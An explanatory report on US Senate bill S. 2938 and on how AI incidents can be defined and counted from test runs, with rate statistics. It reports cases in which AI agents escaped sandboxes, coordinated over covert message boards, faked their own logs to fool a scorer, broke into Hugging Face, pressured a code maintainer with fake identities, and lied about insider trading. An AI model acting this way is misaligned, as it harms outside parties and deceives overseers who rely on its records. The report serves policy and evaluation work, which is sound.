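# Government Testing of Advanced AI for the Likelihood of Adverse Incidents, and the Design of Third-Party Assessment

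## What government testing of AI is, and who does it

Government testing of artificial intelligence means that a state body, or an assessor working on its behalf, runs planned tests on an AI system to learn what harm it could do and how readily it does it. Britain founded the first state institute for this testing in November 2023, and the United States followed within months. Both concentrate on the most capable systems, which a handful of companies build. In both countries, the companies take part voluntarily and could withdraw.

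One attempt to change this is U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to "collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents", according to a sponsors' memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. The term covers events as different as an AI system escaping human control and a serious erosion of the labour market. Most testing so far has measured what a system can do rather than how likely such incidents are.

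### How the bill would work

S. 2938 covers any system whose developer used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. Training compute is a stand-in for capability, and it is practical because a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the system. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) also lists compute among the inputs for choosing which models to test, along with how widely people will be able to use them, and adds that the institute hopes to move beyond such proxies. The threshold in S. 2938 would be hard to change, because a new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. If developers learn to build equally capable systems with less compute, some of those systems will fall below the threshold while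 Congress considers a new definition.

The definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. Each developer must take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, whatever material the programme needs. That may include the code, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model), the software through which people use it, and details of its architecture and training.

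No one may deploy a covered system without meeting those duties. A developer complies by taking part in the testing and handing over material, whatever the results. The fine for a breach is at least $1,000,000 a day, with no stated maximum.

"Deploy" means giving access to the system outside the developer's own custody, which includes publishing the weights but not running the system inside the company. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from a group that works on catastrophic AI risk, describes this as a missed opportunity because it finds no duty to disclose anything before training or internal use begins. The bill is perhaps a little stronger than that, since someone who has started a training run can already be a "developer", and the duty to answer requests does not wait for deployment. But the Secretary has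 to know there is something to request, and the bill does not require developers to announce a training run.

The Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, which has eight tasks:

1. offer standardised and classified testing that collects data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents for a given system;
2. run tests at least as tough as the jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards) that it expects in the real world, using red teams as expert as sophisticated attackers;
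3. arrange classified, independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations, "to the extent feasible";
4. give participants a formal report on the risks and safety measures it has evaluated;
5. develop containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks;
6. supply evidence for standards, guidelines and regulation;
7. help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, slip out of human control or threaten humanity's existence;
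8. draw up options for government oversight, nationalisation among them, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise.

The bill separately defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control.

Only the third task includes the phrase "to the extent feasible", so a department short of money or of assessors with security clearance could run every test itself and plausibly still comply with the law. Money may well be short, since the bill provides no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). The first task calls for data on likelihood but does not specify a unit, such as per test, per user, or per year of service.

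The Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. If the programme opens on day 90, that leaves 270 days to recruit testers, obtain models, test them and write up the lessons. As well as reporting results, the plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether the work needs a new office, a new agency or more money. It must also propose rules that can keep up with gains in algorithmic efficiency, so the drafters evidently saw the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

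S. 2938 would gather evidence before Congress decides whether to regulate. Its stated purpose is to let Congress decide "on the basis of empirical testing". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that Blumenthal also promised the bill would inform the public. The text does little to support that promise, because the reports go to the participants and the plans to Congress, and no clause requires the Department to publish test results.

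### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day the bill was introduced. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on that committee and chairs a subcommittee, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but that industry opposition might be enough to stop it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still lists the referral as the latest action and one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

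The sponsors of S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal, gained a new argument in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported the letter. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections. By the end of September Hawley was promoting a different idea, a law to make companies and users liable for damage done by reckless AI agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Press coverage since then records no hearing or vote on S. 2938.

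The bill has little time left. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican votes. Two Republicans have already put their names to it, which gives it some advantage.

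S. 2938 would give the central role to the Energy Department, but two rival proposals would give it to the Commerce Department. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes both. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner's proposal calls for tests led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading ideas in Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but in early December lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should contain, and President Trump remained hostile to anything that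 might hold the industry back.

### Who tests now

Assessments can be sorted by who conducts them. In a first-party assessment, a developer tests its own system. In a second-party assessment, a customer does the testing, as when a bank tries out a model before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the tester is neither the developer nor a customer. A government can hold more than one of these positions. A ministry that tests a model it means to buy is a second party, even if a government safety institute is testing the same model as a third party.

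The main American body is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of NIST and was called CAISI until 2026. It is to be industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements that provide for testing models before release, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). As of November 2026, it had no permanent leader and no current publication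 programme.

The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, is interested in AI models as tools for attacking and defending computer networks. A memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 directed the agency's AI Security Center to develop fast, classified tests of whether models can detect, create or worsen cyber threats. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the White House's framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models is voluntary for developers. The wider pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

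UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), tests advanced models before and after release. It has described itself as "not a regulator", and it does not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. Its access rests on voluntary agreements, which can fail because of another country's government even if the company is still willing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over. In September 2026 the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing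 the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when a provider's documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or when the Office is investigating an EU-wide risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Providers must cooperate once the Office asks, and those that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office has held these enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act does not require the Office to test every new model before release, and in that respect S. 2938 would go further.

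Private evaluators do much of the remaining work. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and studies how they behave while doing so. Apollo Research focuses on deception, especially whether a model might covertly work against its developer. Both get access to a company's systems by agreement with that company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed with these two, and with Transluce and Goodfire, for a first round of assessments inside its laboratories. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce, as a third party, will examine OpenAI's first-party tests for things they miss.

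### What a test measures

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute used the word more narrowly, to mean assessing capabilities. The four techniques it listed include automated question sets, which test capabilities broadly but not in depth; uplift studies, which compare what people can achieve with a model and with existing tools such as a search engine; and agent evaluations, which give the system tools and a goal and let it act.

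In red-teaming, the fourth technique, human experts probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Unlike a fixed question set, they can adapt as they go. In early work with the firm Faculty AI, the institute found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Those timings are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones. Red-teaming is still useful because a model that refuses a plain request may well comply with a cleverly worded one.

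Two demonstrations that the institute showed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 illustrate the difference between capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do when someone makes it try, and propensity is how often it does something unasked under stated conditions. METR's demonstration tested capability. The experimenters told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. It made a plan, researched its target and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research's demonstration tested propensity. An agent managed the shares of a fictional company and knew that insider trading was illegal. It received messages saying that the firm was close to bankruptcy, and a "colleague" passed on a tip about a coming merger. Nobody told the agent to use the tip, but it did so 70% of the time, then frequently lied about it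 to its manager.

The institute warned against reading the 70% as the likelihood of such conduct in real use, because the demonstration was a single example. The figure may change if the pressure or the wording of the tip changes.

A capability score is even less like an incident rate, which is the share of runs or real uses in which a defined incident occurs. One example is the score on DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time.

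Two models with the same capability score can differ greatly in how often they give usable help with hazardous requests. In an example with invented refusal rates, both score 67% and receive 1,000 such requests each. Model A answers every request and gets 670 right. Model B refuses 95% of them, answers 50, and gets about 34 right, if it is as accurate on those as on the rest. Model A therefore gives usable help about 20 times as often as Model B. Scale looked at refusals separately and found that models still answered in most cases, even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. It did not find the expected pattern of more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low. So the models it tested look more like A than B.

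Even with a measured refusal rate, estimating the likelihood of an incident requires estimates of how many people send such requests, how many of them are malicious, and how many could use a correct answer. Someone first has to decide whether to count the request, the answer or the harm as the incident.

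## What counts as an adverse AI incident

The U.S. Senate bill defines an adverse AI incident as "an incident relating to an artificial intelligence system" that involves at least one of six things:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a "risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
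- a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming behaviour;
- an attempt to carry out any of the above.

The bill's definition of an incident uses the word "incident", which the bill never explains. In ordinary use, an incident happens at a particular time, so two people with the same records can agree on how many there were. But several items on the bill's list do not happen at a particular time.

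Loss of control and scheming are events, so testers can run a system 1,000 times and count the runs in which either occurs. A risk of weaponisation is a standing property, because a model that can help design a pathogen has that ability whether or not anyone asks for help. A tester who treats the risk itself as the incident will therefore find it in every run or in none. To get a meaningful count, the tester has to replace the risk with an event, such as a run in which the model gives usable instructions to a red-teamer posing as a terrorist. The bill does not do this. A threat to infrastructure could mean either an event, such as an intrusion into a power company's network, or a model's ability to carry one out.

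The erosion of labour markets could not happen within a single run of a model. It would build up over years and millions of uses of many companies' systems, and economists would look for it in employment statistics. But S. 2938 calls for data on the likelihood of incidents "for a given advanced AI system", so someone would have to work out one model's share of a national trend. The bill also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and". Read strictly, an erosion counts only if it damages all three, which is probably not what the drafters meant.

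### Loss of control and scheming

Under the bill, any one of seven kinds of behaviour counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The first six are acting contrary to instructions or programming, deviating from rules, changing safety constraints without authorisation, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", and it is the only one that mentions harm. A court might read "otherwise" to mean that the whole list is about harmful behaviour, but the text does not require that reading.

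Suppose a user asks for three bullet points and the model writes five. If the user counts as an operator, the model has behaved "contrary to its instruction", so this is literally a loss-of-control scenario and therefore an adverse AI incident. Now suppose a tester finds 200 of these formatting failures and one attempt to disable a monitoring tool in 10,000 runs, an incident rate of 2.01%. If the developer halves the formatting failures, the rate drops to 1.01%, even though the model is just as likely to try to disable the monitoring tool.

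Conflicting instructions cause a different difficulty. A model's designers may forbid it to help with weapons while an operator tells it to do so. The model then disobeys the operator by refusing or the designers by complying. Both count as incidents, even though testers hope to see a refusal, because the definition does not rank designers above operators.

Scheming behaviour is behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", which includes hiding true capabilities and objectives and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. A false answer is not enough to qualify, so the tester has to judge the purpose of the behaviour, which usually means reading the model's reasoning as well as its output. The share-trading agent in Apollo Research's demonstration, which lied to its manager about a tip, would qualify if the manager counts as an operator, but a lie to a member of the public would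 not. An agent that deceives its operators to disable its own shutdown switch counts under both scheming and loss of control, so the totals for the separate clauses can add up to more than the number of events.

Failed attempts also count as adverse AI incidents under S. 2938. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes one from 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not reach. The agent tried to trick Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages inside OpenAI's research network, into fetching material from the internet on its behalf, but failed.

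Failed attempts are worth recording because whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on the barriers around the system, which change, while the tendency to try depends more on the model. Failures may also be more common than successes, which would make their rate easier to estimate. But a total that combines failures and successes cannot show whether successful attacks are becoming more frequent. The clause on attempts also makes little sense for some of the other items, since it is hard to see how anyone could attempt a risk of weaponisation.

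### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and was supposed to have no contact with the others.

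Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble to tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages in Artifactory, in folder names. Others found the messages and replied, and soon hundreds of agents were sharing out work on ways to fool the program that scored them.

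On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's report, the agents compromised 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

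The break-in was a loss-of-control scenario on almost any reading of S. 2938. It also happened before any deployment as the bill defines it. OpenAI had given nobody outside the company access to the research model, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the public version. The bill's definition of an incident does not depend on deployment, so the break-in would still count. But S. 2938 does not require anyone to report incidents. The Department of Energy would learn of a case like this only by asking the developer, seeing it in the department's own tests, or reading the news.

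It is harder to settle whether the agents were scheming. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had faked part of its own record, so that the log showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the fakes they noticed were small trials. In every case they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. For scheming, S. 2938 requires an intention to deceive "human designers or operators", so a strict reader would find none in these transcripts, but a reader who treats the scorer as one of the designers' oversight mechanisms could find 96 cases.

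The number of incidents is just as uncertain. OpenAI describes a single incident. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, out of about 1,200 that used the message board and tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Each agent made one run at one task, so a tester who counts runs would record about 700 incidents. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

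The rate varies even more than the count:

- Of the 1,200 or so agents on the message board, 58% joined the attack.
- Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.
- Of all the agents launched, the share is much smaller, and the published figures do not fix it. It would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.9% if it launched 80,000.

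An agent's likelihood of joining therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the board. The 700 runs also influenced one another, because the agents shared tools and stolen credentials, and one agent's discovery on 11 July redirected hundreds of others. The usual margin-of-error formulas assume independent runs, so July is much closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such a break-in happens. The count of 700 is still worth recording as a measure of the incident's size.

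Even counting this as one incident depends on where it begins and ends. Agents took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring alert led staff to an agents' message board, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 19 July, agents broke out into OpenAI's computing cluster, and a different unreleased model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats the attacks on its own infrastructure as separate because they did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. That choice is defensible, but another investigator could have counted three or four incidents. OpenAI also chose the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the events of 19 July.

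### Definitions in other laws

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes actual from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which these could plausibly lead to harm, and the term includes near misses. The paper's definition of a "serious AI incident" follows the one then proposed for the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead use the term "critical safety incident" and define it much more narrowly.

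| Term | Trigger | Severity threshold | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: adverse AI incident | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation risk, threat to infrastructure, social erosion, or an attempt | None, except that social erosion must be "significant" | Count, as attempts |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | An AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Do not count |
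| SB 53 and RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Theft of or tampering with weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | Death or injury for weights and loss of control; over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, for catastrophic harm; materially higher catastrophic risk for deception | Count only for deception |
| OECD: AI incident | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | Any actual harm | Do not count |
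| OECD: AI hazard | The same, but harm is only plausible | None | Count |

The OECD's terms would clarify part of S. 2938 by separating hazards from incidents. A risk of weaponisation is a hazard, and an attack on a power grid that causes a blackout is an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be an incident too, since the definition covers development and includes financial and reputational damage to organisations. But the terms do not settle how to count hazards or incidents, because a hazard may be a near miss on a given day or a lasting circumstance, and a "series of events" may be one incident or many.

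Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in did not meet California's threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's explanation was that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. In the copy held by an online archive, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies only to deception, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Severity was the more important obstacle, since nobody died or was injured and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. Someone could still argue that the faked logs counted as deceiving the developer, but the state would then have to find that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

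New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and would probably give the same result. It keeps the evaluation exclusion for deception, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. Developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website set a lower threshold. It covered listed kinds of event, including some autonomous behaviour by a model, whenever they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The July break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording.

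OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" seems to cover near misses, but the limit to third parties excludes everything the agents did to OpenAI's own network, including the clearest warning of what followed, the takeover of Artifactory in June.

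### Incident reports as data

Reported incidents are good evidence that something can happen and of how it can happen. A test of one isolated agent could not have shown hundreds of agents organising an attack together, and testers now know to look for this. Records of near misses may also give warning. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

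Calculating an incident rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of incidents, but incident reports rarely include the number of uses. California's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model, but not how many times the model ran. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in a year and another reports one. If the first ran 40 million agent sessions and the second ran one million, the second developer's rate is ten times as high.

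Incident counts are likely to be too low. Some incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI, for example, did not notice the break-in until after the victim had published the news. Others are kept private. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had not disclosed any escapes by their models, and warned that some might still have happened. Meta disclosed one within days. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May in which agents hijacked a German website. Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable, because a developer that monitors closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

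Outside investigators feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they were conscious that they might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The state laws will not produce much public data soon. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly summaries starting in 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. If the best-known incident of 2026 did not qualify, California's first summary may well be nearly empty, which would be weak evidence that the models are safe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

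### What a countable definition needs

To measure the rate of incidents, testers have to define an incident as an event that leaves a trace at a particular time, such as "the agent runs a command, without permission, on a computer outside its sandbox." They also need a unit for counting, which for isolated agents is naturally the run. If agents can communicate, it is safer to treat the whole batch that the tester launched together as one unit, and to record separately how many runs took part.

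Incidents need a severity scale, with a separate count at each level, so that formatting errors and failed attempts don't hide a change in the number of successful attacks. A simple scale might have four levels: a blocked attempt, a breach of the developer's own systems, a breach of someone else's systems, and death, injury or very large losses. The attempt on Artifactory on 8 May would be at the first level, the takeover in June at the second, and the break-in at Hugging Face at the third.

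Finally, the definition must state who decides whether the event occurred, which records they use and what rule they apply. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search the agents' transcripts and found that at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the record. Some of their earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scorer. The classifier that searched for faked commands missed some by the agent that had started the message board.

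According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's questions for such investigations include which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning changed and whether it took steps to deceive people. To answer these, an observer needs full transcripts stored where the agents cannot edit them. S. 2938 does not name transcripts among the material that the Secretary of Energy may request, although its general wording would probably cover them.

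## Estimating an incident rate from test runs

Testers must first agree on what counts as an incident. If k of n runs contain one, the estimated rate is k/n. Another set of runs would probably give a different count, so testers also need to know how far the true rate could lie from the estimate.

### UK AISI's test of July 2026

In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. Seven models made 122 runs in total, each an attempt to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI had given the models live internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. On the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped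 the test within an hour.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use, took the most serious ones. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

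An agent took at least one unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. Runs can be counted consistently because each one either contains an incident or does not. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, but that figure has no clear meaning. As with the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could divide the same activity into more or fewer actions, and the result could even exceed 100% if agents took enough actions. UK AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

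### From a count to an interval

A tester can find the range of plausible true rates by checking which rates fit the result. If the true rate were 4.5%, 122 runs would produce about 5.5 incidents on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. (The standard deviation measures how much the count varies by chance, and equals √(np(1−p)) for n runs and a true rate p.) The observed 10 incidents would then be 1.96 standard deviations above the average, which is the usual cut-off for 95% confidence. If the true rate were 14.4%, the average would be 17.6 incidents, and 10 would be 1.96 standard deviations below it. The plausible true rates are therefore those between 4.5% and 14.4%.

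This range, 4.5% to 14.4%, is the 95% Wilson interval. Solving for the two end points gives the general formula, where p̂ is k/n and z is 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% describes the method. If testers used it on a great many tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), which here yields 3.3% to 13.1%. It works badly for rare incidents. If the test runs produce no incidents, the interval is zero to zero, which wrongly implies that even a few runs can prove the system safe.

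UK AISI also gave the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten bad runs were Mythos 5's, so the remaining one was the other model's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
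| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall 8.2% is an average weighted by how many runs UK AISI gave each model, so it is not the rate of any single model. If all 122 runs had gone to Mythos 5, about 26 bad runs would have been expected. S. 2938 calls for data on each system, so its testers would need to use each model's separate results and accept their wider intervals.

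These results are decent evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol under these conditions, even though their intervals overlap a little. If the two models had the same rate, a split at least as lopsided as nine against one would come up only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts).

It is much weaker evidence that the other five models are safe. If their 44 runs were divided equally, each model had about nine. A model with Mythos 5's measured rate of 21% would still have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

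### When no incident occurs

Many tests will end with no incidents, and the number of runs then limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, one run is incident-free with probability 1−p, and n independent runs are all incident-free with probability (1−p)^n. The highest plausible rate is the value of p that makes this last probability 5%. Taking logarithms of (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

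Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 clean runs show that it is below 0.3%. (For the 44 clean runs above, the rule gives 6.8% rather than 8.0%, mostly because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval puts half on each.)

Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without an incident. If one incident occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the tester needs about 474,000 runs to support the same claim. At an illustrative cost of $10 a run, the test with no incidents costs $3 million for one model.

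Even that rate may be too high for a popular product. If people use a system 10 million times a day and 1 use in 100,000 leads to an incident, there will be about 100 incidents a day. To show that there will be fewer than one a day on average, the tester would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, which would take 30 million clean runs.

The classic statement of this problem is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

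AI testers don't have to wait years, because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. But developers replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each one. To reuse evidence from an old model, a tester must assume that the new one behaves similarly, and the table above shows how much two models of the same period can differ.

### Runs that resemble one another

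All of this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but runs of the same scenario usually aren't independent. Most runs of a scenario that contains a tempting shortcut may end in an incident, while perhaps none will if the scenario has no such shortcut.

Suppose two tests each run 12 scenarios 10 times per scenario and record 12 incidents. In the first test, the incidents are spread across many scenarios. In the second, ten come from one scenario and two from another. Both tests give a rate of 10%, and the usual formula gives both the same standard error (the expected size of the chance error in an estimate), 2.7 percentage points. But the second test's rate depends heavily on two unusual scenarios. Without the worse one, the rate would have been under 2%.

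A clustered standard error accounts for this. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the tester calculates the incident rate for each scenario, finds the standard deviation of the 12 rates, and divides it by √12. For the second test this gives 8.3 percentage points, three times the usual figure.

Differences of this size occur in real tests too. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out clustered standard errors and related methods for tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such methods, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those testers typically report. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so if it is three times as large as reported, the test provides only a ninth of the information it seems to.

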